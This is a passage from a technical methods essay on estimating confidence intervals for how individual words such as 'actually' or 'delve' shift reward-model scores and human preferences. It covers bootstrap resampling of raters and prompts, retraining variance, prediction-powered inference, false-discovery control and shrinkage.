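A careless rater's label contains less information than a careful one's, and an interval can take this into account. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the score gap by a "rationality" factor that depends on the rater's background:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\big(c(x)\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)$$

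Here *x* describes the rater by age, education, familiarity with chatbots and so on. With a gap of 1 logit, a rater whose factor is 2 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and one whose factor is 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The method alternates between improving the score coefficients θ and the rationality coefficients γ, and then computes the information about θ as

$$\tilde I=I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\gamma}I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}I_{\gamma\theta}$$

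The part after the minus sign is information that goes into estimating the raters' rationality. Subtracting it widens the intervals for scores.

This model lets raters differ in how consistently they choose, but hardly at all in what they want, because they all share one reward function. It can represent someone who dislikes a word that others like only by giving that person a negative factor, which would also reverse their preferences about accuracy, clarity and everything else. The model therefore doesn't fit two groups with opposite feelings about "actually". It also gives two people with the same background the same factor, and its intervals treat repeated judgements by one person as independent.

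Liu, Lu and Sun did test coverage, using simulated data for which they set three reward coefficients and two rationality coefficients. They ran 2,000 simulations for each sample size. The nominal 95% intervals for the coefficients contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. The intervals for scores were slightly too narrow with 200 comparisons (91.7% to 94.3% coverage) and 400 comparisons (92.2% to 92.3%), and about right with 600 (94.9% to 95.3%).

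The theory behind the intervals assumes that the number of features stays fixed while the number of comparisons grows without limit. The application to real data is much further from these conditions than the simulation. It uses 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and a frozen representation with 2,048 features. Training on 80% of the pairs leaves about 17 comparisons per reward coefficient, compared with between 67 and 200 in the simulation.

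Some of the published intervals are also probably far too narrow. The rationality coefficient for people aged 35 to 44 has an interval from 0.183 to 0.192, which implies a standard error of about 0.0023. Each comparison contributes at most a quarter of its squared score gap to the statistical information about such a coefficient. To reach that precision with 42,306 comparisons, typical score gaps would have to exceed 4, even if every participant were in that age group. The two example answer pairs printed in the paper have gaps of 0.02 and 1.55. The true uncertainty is larger still because each person made repeated judgements, and age varies only between the 1,500 people.

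The intervals for score differences, by contrast, are probably too wide. In one example, two film reviews score 0.494 and 0.472, with an interval for the difference from −1.138 to 1.183. The formula adds the variances of the two scores because it assumes that answers from different chatbots are independent. But the uncertainty is in the coefficients, which both scores share. The same mistake raised the standard error for "kindly" from 0.103 to 0.163. The paper's other formula, for answers that aren't independent, is an upper bound and gives even wider intervals. If either formula were used to compare a response with and without one word, the interval could be so wide that no word would ever appear to have an effect. The correct variance is easy to compute from the same matrix, using the difference between the two lists of features.

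To test the intervals, Liu, Lu and Sun picked the best of up to 128 answers by the lower end of each score's interval instead of by the score itself. According to a separate reward model, not human judges, choosing by the lower end did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin (about 2% for the basic method with 128 answers). This suggests that the intervals contain some information about which scores to distrust.

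### Testing coverage against people

None of these four studies tested the effect of a single token, and only one measured how often its intervals contained the truth.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Source of the truth | Coverage measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Whether ensemble members disagree more where errors are larger | Stand-in model trained on human labels | No |
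| *RewardUQ* | Whether bounds hold on average within groups of pairs | Benchmark labels | No |
| Pan and colleagues (UARM) | Accuracy on the responses with the narrowest intervals | Held-out ratings | No, only proved under assumptions |
| Liu, Lu and Sun | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true value | Simulated data | Yes, 92% to 96% |

Coverage can be tested against human choices, but this takes many ratings because the true share of raters who prefer a response also has to be estimated. Suppose a reward model predicts that share with a stated standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If 400 new people rate the pair, the share observed among them also has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the model's stated error is correct, the predicted and observed shares should differ by less than 6.9 points about 95% of the time. If its real standard error were 5 points, they would be that close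 only about 78% of the time. Distinguishing these cases would take roughly 100 pairs and 40,000 ratings, and more if the model makes related errors on many of the pairs.

Simulation is far cheaper. A researcher can set a word's true effect to any value, generate labels, retrain the model many times and count how often the interval contains that value. The result holds only for raters who behave like the simulated ones, so it helps to include accidental errors, repeated judgements by the same person and groups with opposite preferences.

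## How is an interval for one word's effect built?

A word's effect is the difference between the scores of two nearly identical responses, so most of the error in one score is also in the other. Suppose that each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 logit across retrained models, and that the two errors have a correlation of 0.95. The standard deviation of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2-2\times0.95\times0.5\times0.5}\approx0.16$$

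Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.71, and the upper bound that Liu, Lu and Sun offer for dependent answers gives 1.0. An effect of 0.4 logit would look like noise with either figure, but it is 2.5 standard errors from zero when the calculation includes the correlation between the scores. As with ensembles, subtracting one score from the other within each retrained model accounts for that correlation, so we don't have to estimate it.

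### The procedure

1. Write down the target quantity, the word, the edit that removes or inserts it, and the evaluation texts, before looking at any results.
2. Draw raters at random with replacement, and separately draw prompts with replacement. Keep the labels that belong to both a drawn rater and a drawn prompt.
3. Train a reward model on these labels with a new seed. Do this at least twice per resample, and repeat it with other base models if the claim isn't limited to one.
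4. In each model, score every evaluation text with and without the word, subtract, and average the differences.
5. Split the variance of the result into parts due to the evaluation texts, the attribution method, the labels and the seed.
6. Build the interval from the parts that belong to the target quantity.

Step 2 is a form of the bootstrap. The simplest version resamples single labels, but this treats labels from the same rater as independent and so ignores the design effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this mistake in experiments on language models by always resampling whole clusters. For one set of results, the paper had only an overall rate from 670 generated answers to 52 prompts. It calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations, which makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as it would be if all 670 answers were treated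 as independent.

Raters and prompts usually cross, so there are two kinds of cluster. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, resamples the rows and columns of a table independently and keeps the cells where they meet. If a rater comes up twice and a prompt three times, each label that the rater gave on that prompt counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates with participants and test items. (All six copies have to stay on the same side of any split between training and validation data.)

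No bootstrap gets the variance exactly right for crossed data, according to a proof by McCullagh that Owen cites, but we can calculate how far off each version is. For an average of *N* ratings, the approximate variances are

$$\text{true: }\frac{\nu_A\sigma_A^2+\nu_B\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2}{N}\qquad\text{single labels: }\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2}{N}$$

$$\text{pigeonhole: }\ \text{true variance}+2\times\text{single-label variance}$$

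σ²_A is the variance between raters, σ²_B the variance between prompts, and σ²_E the remaining noise. For a typical rating, ν_A is the number of ratings from the same rater and ν_B the number on the same prompt. In Netflix's film ratings, Owen's example, these are about 646 per customer and 56,200 per film, so resampling single ratings misses nearly all of the variance from customers and films.

Owen calls the pigeonhole bootstrap mildly conservative as long as the noise variance σ²_E doesn't dominate, but in preference data it often does. Juzek and Ward's experiment had about 135 ratings per pair, with a variance of 0.006 between pairs and 0.244 in noise. If participants had no stable differences, the true standard error was 1.6 percentage points. Resampling single ratings would estimate it at 0.8, and the pigeonhole bootstrap at 2.0. Owen's remedy is to take the pigeonhole variance and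 subtract twice the variance obtained by resampling single ratings. This gives a standard error of 1.6 here, but it can produce a negative variance in other datasets.

If each prompt has only one rater, the pigeonhole bootstrap can make the standard error up to 1.7 times too large, and resampling only raters while keeping all their prompts is better. If the dataset doesn't identify raters, resampling prompts is the best available option, but the interval then omits most of the uncertainty from having a limited number of raters.

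These formulas are for averages. Owen argues that a bootstrap that works for averages should also work for regression coefficients, and that if a bootstrap fails for averages, it can't be trusted with anything more complicated. A fine-tuned language model is much more complicated, so its intervals need checking.

### One word, two intervals

Suppose deleting "actually" from 500 evaluation texts lowers one model's score by an average of 0.12 logit, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across texts. The standard error from the choice of texts is 0.8/√500 = 0.036, so the 95% interval for this model's average effect is 0.05 to 0.19. RATE's intervals are also for a single, fixed reward model.

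Now suppose that retrained models' average effects have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the result is to describe the training procedure, this variance belongs in the interval too:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{0.036^2+0.15^2}\approx0.154$$

The interval becomes −0.18 to 0.42. The 0.12 is good evidence that this model rewards "actually", but it doesn't establish whether models trained this way usually do. The wider interval still assumes the 0.15 is known exactly. If it was estimated from only ten retrained models, the multiplier should be 2.26 (from the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96, and the interval would run from −0.23 to 0.47.

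To find out how much of the 0.15 is due to the seed, a researcher can train two models on each resample. With effects *a* and *b* from the same labels and different seeds,

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=\text{mean of }\frac{(a-b)^2}{2},\qquad\hat\sigma^2_{\text{labels}}=\text{Var}\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)-\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{2}$$

where the mean and the variance run over resamples. Suppose the result is 0.12 for the labels and 0.09 for the seed, which together make 0.15.

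| Source | Standard deviation of the estimate | Share of the variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation texts | 0.036 | 5% | More texts |
| Labels | 0.12 | 61% | More raters and prompts |
| Seed | 0.09 | 34% | Averaging over more training runs |

Using ten times as many texts would only narrow the interval to −0.17 to 0.41. Averaging 20 runs on the original labels would remove nearly all the uncertainty due to the random seed. If the mean stayed at 0.12, the interval would then be −0.13 to 0.37.

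It is tempting to go further and divide the whole 0.15 by √20, which would give an interval of 0.02 to 0.22 and an apparently significant effect. But all 20 models learned from the same dataset (or from resamples of it), so averaging can't remove the variance due to the labels. Golchian and Wright measured the consequences of this mistake in small simulated regression problems with a known answer. They refitted models on resampled data up to 20 times, built an interval for each explanation, and repeated this 1,000 times. Intervals that treated the refitted models as independent generally had poor coverage. The usual correction replaces 1/*k* with a larger factor in the variance of an average over *k* models:

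$$\widehat{\text{Var}}=\Big(\frac1k+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)\,s^2$$

where *s*² is the variance between the models' estimates and *n* the number of examples in each split. Golchian and Wright say that this helps, although it depends on strong assumptions that real data often violate.

But the correction doesn't suit word effects, because it was designed for prediction errors on held-out data, and the evaluation texts for a word needn't come from the labeled data. In *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) cite a recommendation to use the correction with 25 refits, each on a random 90% of the data. These subsamples share most of their labels, so for a statistic that behaves like an average, the spread across refits captures only about a ninth of the variance due to labels, and the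 correction would shrink that further. A bootstrap resample is as large as the original dataset, so the spread across resamples estimates the label variance directly.

Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation of 10 to 15 refits, which is still a useful guide, and the package warns users who run fewer than 10.

Differences between attribution methods need separate treatment. Some of the variation is random, as when a language model rewrites the same response differently each time, and averaging over repeated rewrites reduces it. But deletion and Shapley values measure different things, so if deletion gives 0.12 and a Shapley value gives 0.30, it is more informative to report the two numbers side by side. Substitutes for a word like "delve" are an exception if the claim compares "delve" with its synonyms in general. The synonyms are then a sample, so the standard error should include the variation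 between "look into", "explore" and "examine".

Results are also best reported separately for each base model. With only three base models, an interval across them would use a multiplier of 4.3 on the standard error, and the available models aren't a random sample from any population.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) shows how much it matters to include both models and texts. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds, and measured how closely its guesses about whom a pronoun refers to follow gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. They then tried to reduce it by training on sentences with swapped pronouns, either from the beginning or only in an extra phase at the end. The correlation was 0.064 lower with training from the beginning than with the extra phase.

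| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| The 60 test occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Someone who had resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear improvement. In another comparison, each model had a counterpart that started from the same pretraining run, and Sellam and colleagues used the same resampled seeds and occupations for both. This pairing preserves the correlation between the two models' errors, as subtracting scores within each model does when estimating a word's effect. The estimated reduction was 0.162, with a p-value of 0.001, even though the results for the two groups of models overlapped.

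### Planting an effect, and removing all of them

A researcher can test such an interval by simulating raters whose preference for the word is known. The researcher uses an existing reward model to score every response in the dataset with "actually" deleted, then adds 0.1 logit to the score of each response that originally contained it. A new choice for every pair is then drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the true effect of "actually" in these labels is 0.1 logit.

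Repeating the whole procedure 200 times, with newly drawn labels each time, measures coverage with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 95% from 88%. But this takes 4,000 training runs at 20 per interval, so most researchers would have to use a small model.

Two kinds of coverage are worth recording: how often the intervals contain the average that the learning procedure would produce, and how often they contain the planted effect. Golchian and Wright measured the first, calculating the average from 10,000 repetitions. Suppose the models recover 0.06 on average when the planted effect is 0.1, because pretraining pulls the word's effect towards zero. An interval could then have excellent coverage of 0.06 but poor coverage of 0.1, which would make it a reliable guide to the learning procedure's average result but not to the raters' preferences.

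Simulated raters may be easier to learn from than people, so a variation of the test starts from the real labels. The analyst inserts "forsooth" into one response, chosen at random, in each of 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. Raters never saw the word, so the response that now contains it won about half the time. Reversing 5% of the labels that went against it raises its share of wins to 52.5%, an effect of 0.1 logit. Because the word is placed at random, it isn't confounded with length or quality, so the test can't show how well the method handles confounding. Reber and colleagues did build confounding into their test of typos and initial vowels, but they altered only the evaluation texts and never retrained the reward model.

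The opposite check removes the preference information from the labels. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes PIMP, which shuffles the outcomes in the training data many times, retrains the model each time, and recalculates the importance of each feature. For preference data, the equivalent is to toss a coin for each pair and swap "chosen" and "rejected" if it lands heads. Any word effect in the retrained models then comes from the base model, the training process or chance.

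Wu's experiment with 50% swapped labels was in effect one such test, and longer responses still tended to score higher. The same could happen with a word. If models trained on shuffled labels gave "actually" an average effect of 0.10, an estimate of 0.12 from the real labels would be almost no evidence of what raters prefer. The p-value is (k + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the number of shuffled runs and k is the number of those runs whose effect is at least as extreme as the real one. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 shuffled runs.

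Shuffling the labels has two weaknesses. It removes the raters' preferences for accuracy and clarity as well as any preference for the word, so a word that often accompanies good answers will still stand out from the shuffled results. Also, a model trained on pure noise may vary more or less between runs than one trained on real preferences, so the spread of the shuffled results can't replace the standard error. If a script can move the word between responses, a narrower test is to keep the labels and randomly choose which response in each informative pair contains the word. This removes only the connection between the word and the raters' choices, and keeps their other preferences.

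### Correcting the model with fresh human choices

New human judgements are needed to measure how far the average model's predictions are from the raters' judgements, because retraining can't reveal this. Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of new judgements with a large number of model predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and proved that its intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions.

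For a word, the quantity of interest could be the share of choices that go to a response with the word over the same response without it. Let *g* be the share that the reward model predicts for a pair, and let *Z* be 1 if a rater chooses the version with the word and 0 otherwise. With *L* rated pairs and *U* unrated ones, the estimator, in the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives, is

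$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}}g\;+\;\frac1L\sum_{\text{rated}}(Z-\lambda g)$$

With λ = 1, the first term is the model's average prediction on the unrated pairs, and the second corrects it by the model's average error on the rated pairs. Suppose the model predicts that people will choose the version with the word 52.7% of the time, on average, over 10,000 unrated pairs. On 400 rated pairs it predicts 53.2%, but people choose that version 51.0% of the time. The estimate is 52.7 + (51.0 − 53.2) = 50.5%.

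If the model is biased, both terms contain the same bias and it cancels. This works for any λ fixed in advance, and it makes retraining unnecessary if the claim is about people, because the correction also removes whatever is peculiar to one training run. Setting λ to 0 leaves the ordinary average of the human choices. With λ = 1 and poor predictions, the interval can be wider than the one from human choices alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. It therefore chooses λ from the data. The variance is smallest at

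$$\lambda=\frac{\text{Cov}(Z,g)}{\text{Var}(g)\,(1+L/U)}$$

and if there are many more unrated pairs than rated ones, it is then about 1−ρ² times the variance from human choices alone, where ρ is the correlation between choices and predictions.

ρ is small for word effects. If the effect of "actually" varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.8 logit, as in the example, the predicted shares have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Even if every prediction were right, they would explain only about 12% of the variance in single choices, because the rest comes from the unpredictability of individual raters. The standard error for 400 choices would fall from 2.5 points to about 2.35. The interval around the 50.5% would run from about 46% to 55%, and detecting a 2.4-point preference would still take about 3,000 independent judgements instead of 3,400. A few hundred fresh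 comparisons are enough to show that a reward model badly misjudges a word, but not to confirm an effect of the usual size.

The method helps more when there are few pairs with many ratings each, because it removes variation between pairs but not the noise in individual choices. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, most of the standard error came from having only 30 pairs. A reward model that predicted each pair's true share perfectly could have cut it from 1.6 points to 0.8, and one whose predictions correlated at 0.5 with the true shares could have cut it to about 1.45. Juzek and Ward would have needed only the model's predictions for thousands of unrated pairs, selected for strong contrast as the 30 were.

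For the basic version of the method to be valid, the model must be independent of the fresh labels, and the rated and unrated examples must be independent draws from the same distribution (*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, 2025). A researcher therefore can't reuse the labels that trained the reward model, or collect ratings only for pairs that look interesting. The fresh raters should come from the population that the claim is about. If each rater judges several pairs, the researcher has to account for that in the standard error, for instance by resampling raters. The correction applies only to the comparison that people judged, so ratings of "actually" don't correct the estimate for "delve".

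When labels are too scarce to set any aside, the same labels can be used for both training and correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into several parts. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and use the one left out to correct that model's predictions. They found this consistently more powerful than reserving some labels only for correction, and its intervals varied less. Using this method with reward models requires one training run per part.

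### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Full retraining takes many runs because both the labels and the seed have to vary. Fifty resamples with five seeds each would take 250 runs. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) try to reduce this to as few as four. They train one network on the real data and a second, from the same random starting weights, on artificial data whose labels are the average output of untrained networks. The second network shows how much the starting weights still influence predictions after training. Subtracting that influence from the first network's predictions removes the seed's contribution. Doing this on the original data and on one resample takes four networks.

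An interval from one resample is valid in theory, but its multiplier of 12.7 makes it about five times as wide, on average, as an interval with a known standard error. With three resamples (eight networks), it is about 1.5 times as wide. The theory assumes very wide networks that start from random weights and learn to predict numbers. Reward models start from pretrained weights and learn from choices, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, and a planted-effect test would be needed to check whether the method still works.

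| Substitute | What its spread includes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same labels | Seed | Variation from the labels |
| One new seed per resample | Labels and seed together | The split between the two |
| New output layers on a frozen representation | Labels, through the last layer only | Changes in the representation |
| The method of Huang and colleagues | Labels, with the seed's part removed | Its guarantee, for fine-tuned language models |

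All four keep the same base model, so none allows for what a different pretraining run would have done.

Training one new model per resample is usually the best compromise, since an interval for a single model's estimate requires only the total variance. Training only a new output layer per resample takes far less compute, and a researcher can correct the resulting spread with a few full training runs. If the standard deviation across fully retrained models is three times that across new output layers for a few test words, tripling the output-layer standard error is a reasonable guess for similar words, though rare words may well differ.

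Researchers could also share the work of retraining. Sellam and colleagues published all 25 of their models, each of which took about 1,700 hours of computing on Google's specialized chips, along with the code for their bootstrap. A public set of reward models, each retrained with a new seed on resampled raters and prompts, would let anyone calculate an interval for any word by scoring texts, without training a model.

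## Which findings survive when thousands of words are tested?

Once a researcher has retrained the reward models, calculating an interval for every word in the vocabulary requires only more scoring. If the researcher then reports the words with the largest estimated effects, a word may be on the list because its effect is large or because its estimate contains a large error. When most effects are small, error is often the main reason.

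### The top of the list

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 words at the 5% level, with 400 independent informative judgements for each. Fifty of the words shift raters' choices by 2.4 percentage points, and the other 950 have no effect. With so few judgements, the power is 16%, so the tests detect 50 × 0.16 = 8 of the real effects. They also flag 950 × 0.05 ≈ 48 words with no effect. About 86% of the reported words are therefore false findings.

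Looking only at the largest estimates doesn't solve the problem. The standard error is 0.1 logit, and the real effects are slightly smaller than that. Among 950 words with no real effect, the largest estimate will on average be about 0.32 logit, more than three times any of the real effects. An effect of that size would mean that raters chose the response with the word 58% of the time.

Rare words crowd both ends of a list sorted by estimated effect because their estimates are noisier. A word with only 25 informative pairs, for example, has a standard error of 0.4 logit. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, show this with US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. The odds of using "baby" and its variants were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, but the odds of using "April", a less informative word, were 7.4 times as high. Sorting by the difference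 in proportions instead puts very common words such as "the" and "to" at the top. Monroe and colleagues advise against simply deleting such words, because that would remove "her", which almost certainly has political content in this debate.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 words and a 5% significance level, a p-value has to be below 0.00005, so the estimate must be about 4.1 standard errors from zero. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%.

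Most researchers would accept a few false findings in exchange for more real ones. They can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level *q*:

1. Sort the p-values of all *m* words from smallest to largest.
2. Give the word in position *k* the threshold *kq*/*m*.
3. Find the last word whose p-value is no higher than its threshold.
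4. Report that word and every word before it.

With 1,000 words and *q* = 10%, the first few rows might look like this:

| Position | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.00028 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.00060 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.00110 | 0.0005 |

If no later word passes, the researcher reports the first three, even though the second missed its own threshold. With a cut-off of 0.0003, at most about 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3 words without an effect would pass by chance, which is 10% of the three reported.

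The commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* who counted web addresses in Anthropic's preference data also counted the phrase "I don't know". It occurred only in the preferred response in 165 examples and only in the rejected one in 230. That gives log-odds of −0.33, with a standard error of 0.10 and a p-value of about 0.001, which would be good evidence of an association for a phrase chosen in advance. In a search through 1,000 phrases, it would pass at *q* = 10% only if about a dozen of them had p-values that small. The log-odds for "https://" are 20 standard errors from zero and would survive any correction, although the association is still confounded.

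The procedure doesn't make up for a lack of data. With 400 judgements per word, it would report no effects in about four out of five studies. With 3,400, it would typically report about 20 of the 50 real effects, along with two false ones.

The procedure also relies on correct p-values. If every standard error were half its correct size, as in Juzek and Ward's chi-square test, the procedure would wrongly report effects for roughly 260 of the 950 words that have none, despite its nominal 10% false discovery rate. Reaching a p-value as small as 0.0001 by shuffling labels and retraining also takes at least 9,999 runs.

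The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but errors in word effects can also be negatively correlated. For example, a reward model can attribute part of the effect of "intricate" to "delve", making the estimate for "delve" too high and the one for "intricate" too low. A stricter version, which is valid under any correlation, divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, or about 7.5 for 1,000 words.

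### Shrinking the estimates

Controlling false discoveries decides which words to report, but leaves their estimated effects as inflated as before. Shrinkage corrects the estimates themselves. If the true effects of all words follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, the best estimate for one word is

$$\text{shrunk estimate}=\text{estimate}\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

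This is the same weighting we used with the base model as the prior, except that the prior now comes from the other words. The spread of their estimates also gives τ, because the variance of the estimates is τ² plus the error variance. If 1,000 estimates with a standard error of 0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.14, τ² is about 0.14² − 0.1² = 0.0096, so τ is about 0.1.

Here are three invented estimates with τ = 0.1:

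| Word | Informative pairs | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "forsooth" | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| "kindly" | 1,600 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| "however" | 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.05 |

The table could reasonably be sorted by any of its last four columns except the standard error, and each would put a different word first. "Forsooth" has the largest raw estimate, "however" has the most certain effect, and "kindly" has the largest effect after shrinkage. The shrunk estimates are the ones to use for finding which word raters reward most.

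If the assumed distribution is right, shrunk estimates need no further correction for having been picked from the top of the list. But a single normal curve describes the effects poorly when most words have no effect and a few have a sizeable one. If all 50 real effects in the example are positive, τ is about 0.02, and the formula shrinks an estimate of 0.32 to 0.014. Given that exactly 50 of the 1,000 words have an effect, there is a 42% chance that this word is one of them, and its expected effect is 0.04.

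Monroe and colleagues apply the same idea to raw word counts, and researchers widely use their method to compare two bodies of text. Applied to chosen (C) and rejected (R) responses, the difference for a word *w* is

$$\hat\delta_w=\log\frac{y^C_w+\alpha_w}{n^C+\alpha_0-y^C_w-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y^R_w+\alpha_w}{n^R+\alpha_0-y^R_w-\alpha_w}$$

$$z_w\approx\frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y^C_w+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y^R_w+\alpha_w}}}$$

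where *y* is the word's count in each group, *n* the group's total number of words, and α_w a number of imaginary extra occurrences, in proportion to how common the word is in general. α₀ is the sum of these over all words. Monroe and colleagues sort words by *z*.

If the chosen and rejected responses contain a million words each, and "sonder" occurs four times in the chosen ones and never in the rejected ones, its raw log-odds ratio is infinite. Adding α = 2 to each count reduces the ratio to log(6/2) = 1.1, with a *z* of only 1.3. "Kindly", with counts of 600 and 500 and α = 500, has a log-odds ratio of about 0.10 but a *z* of 2.2, so it now ranks above "sonder" by *z*.

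For preference data, this method works best as a first screen. It predicts word use from the group because, as Monroe and colleagues argue, a senator's party influences word choice, not the reverse. Raters, however, choose a response after reading its words, so a regression that predicts their choice from the words suits preference data better. The method also ignores which responses were paired and treats five uses of a word in one response as five independent observations.

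### How certain is a rank?

A rank depends on the estimates for all the other words, so an interval for one word's effect doesn't show how secure its rank is. After shrinkage, the remaining uncertainty about an effect has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2\,\text{SE}^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}}$$

which is 0.089 for "forsooth" and 0.045 for "kindly". The difference between their shrunk estimates is 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.1 if their errors are independent. The chance that "kindly" really has the larger effect is therefore only about 73%.

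For a long list, a researcher can draw a plausible effect for every word, sort the words by effect, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of a word's ranks is a 95% interval for its rank. If errors are correlated between words, as they are when all estimates come from the same retrained models, the draws must reflect that correlation.

Such intervals are often very wide. With 1,000 words and both τ and the standard error at 0.1 logit, only one or two of the original top ten words would rank in the top ten again if the study were repeated exactly. This assumes the same base model, and changing the base model also reorders the words.

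### Testing again on fresh data

The strongest check is to test the top-ranked words on data that wasn't used to select them. Selection can't have inflated the new estimates, and there are far fewer tests.

In the example, 56 words passed the first test. Suppose the researcher collects 3,400 fresh judgements for each, using pairs that differ only in the word, and requires a significant effect in the same direction as before. About six of the eight real effects will pass, along with one of the 48 false ones. This takes about 190,000 judgements, compared with 3.4 million for testing all 1,000 words this way, but it misses the other 42 real effects, which failed the first test. Only 400 fresh judgements per word would be too few, because on average they would confirm about one real effect and one false one.

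The fresh data needed to confirm a word's effect depends on what is being estimated. Estimates for one model need new texts, estimates for the training procedure need new labels and training runs, and estimates for people need new raters and prompts. If a researcher splits an existing dataset in two, the same raters and prompts shouldn't appear in both halves. Even a proper split preserves any confounding, because responses with links, for example, will differ from their rivals in the same ways in both halves. New pairs that differ only in the word avoid this confounding.

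### Grouping words into features

Grouping words with similar effects leaves fewer hypotheses to test and more data for each. Suppose 20 words each have the same 2.4-point effect and 400 informative pairs, with little overlap between their pairs. Together they have about 8,000 informative pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.022 logit. If the researcher sorts all 1,000 words into 50 such groups, the power to detect this group's effect is about 84% even after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 16% for a single word without any correction.

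However, a result for the group doesn't apply to any particular word. If only one of the 20 words has an effect, the group's average is 0.005 logit and the test will almost certainly miss it. Opposite effects also cancel, as may have happened with "nuanced" and the other words in Juzek and Ward's experiment. Researchers have to form the groups without looking at the words' estimated effects, or the selection problem returns.

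Sparse autoencoders find groups automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a list of numbers **e** as a combination of a few features from a fixed set:

$$z=\text{largest entries of }(W_{\text{enc}}\,e+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes ê as close to **e** as possible while keeping nearly all entries of *z* at zero. Each nonzero entry measures how strongly one feature is present.

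In an early case from 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* used autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers of a reward model. It used a gradient approximation to narrow these down to 300 candidates, then removed each candidate from the model's internal representation to measure its exact effect on the score. For one response, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02.

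The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so the features it found may matter less in ordinary text. In a small test with newly written prompts, the features for thanking and for repeated text had the expected effect, but features that responded to film titles and names of famous people did not lead to prompts that worked.

### Features of the preference data

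Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply sparse autoencoders to the preference data rather than to a reward model. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair. An autoencoder then learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active in a typical pair. This step doesn't use the raters' labels, so it can't favour features that happen to fit their choices.

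To find out what a feature means, Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five pairs with high values for that feature and have it describe what distinguishes the two responses. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values after a Bonferroni correction. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

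They test each feature's effect on the labels with a logistic regression that controls for length:

$$P(\text{A chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

where *z*ⱼ is the feature's value and ℓ the difference in word count. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19. Such effects are many times larger than the 2.4 points for typical chatbot words. A feature that separates 10% of 50,000 pairs also has a standard error of only about 0.7 points, so multiple testing is a minor concern here.

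Confounding is a greater problem. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasis on environmental sustainability is associated with a win rate 34 points lower. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues attribute this to sustainability being irrelevant to the prompts rather than to raters disliking it. They say that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them.

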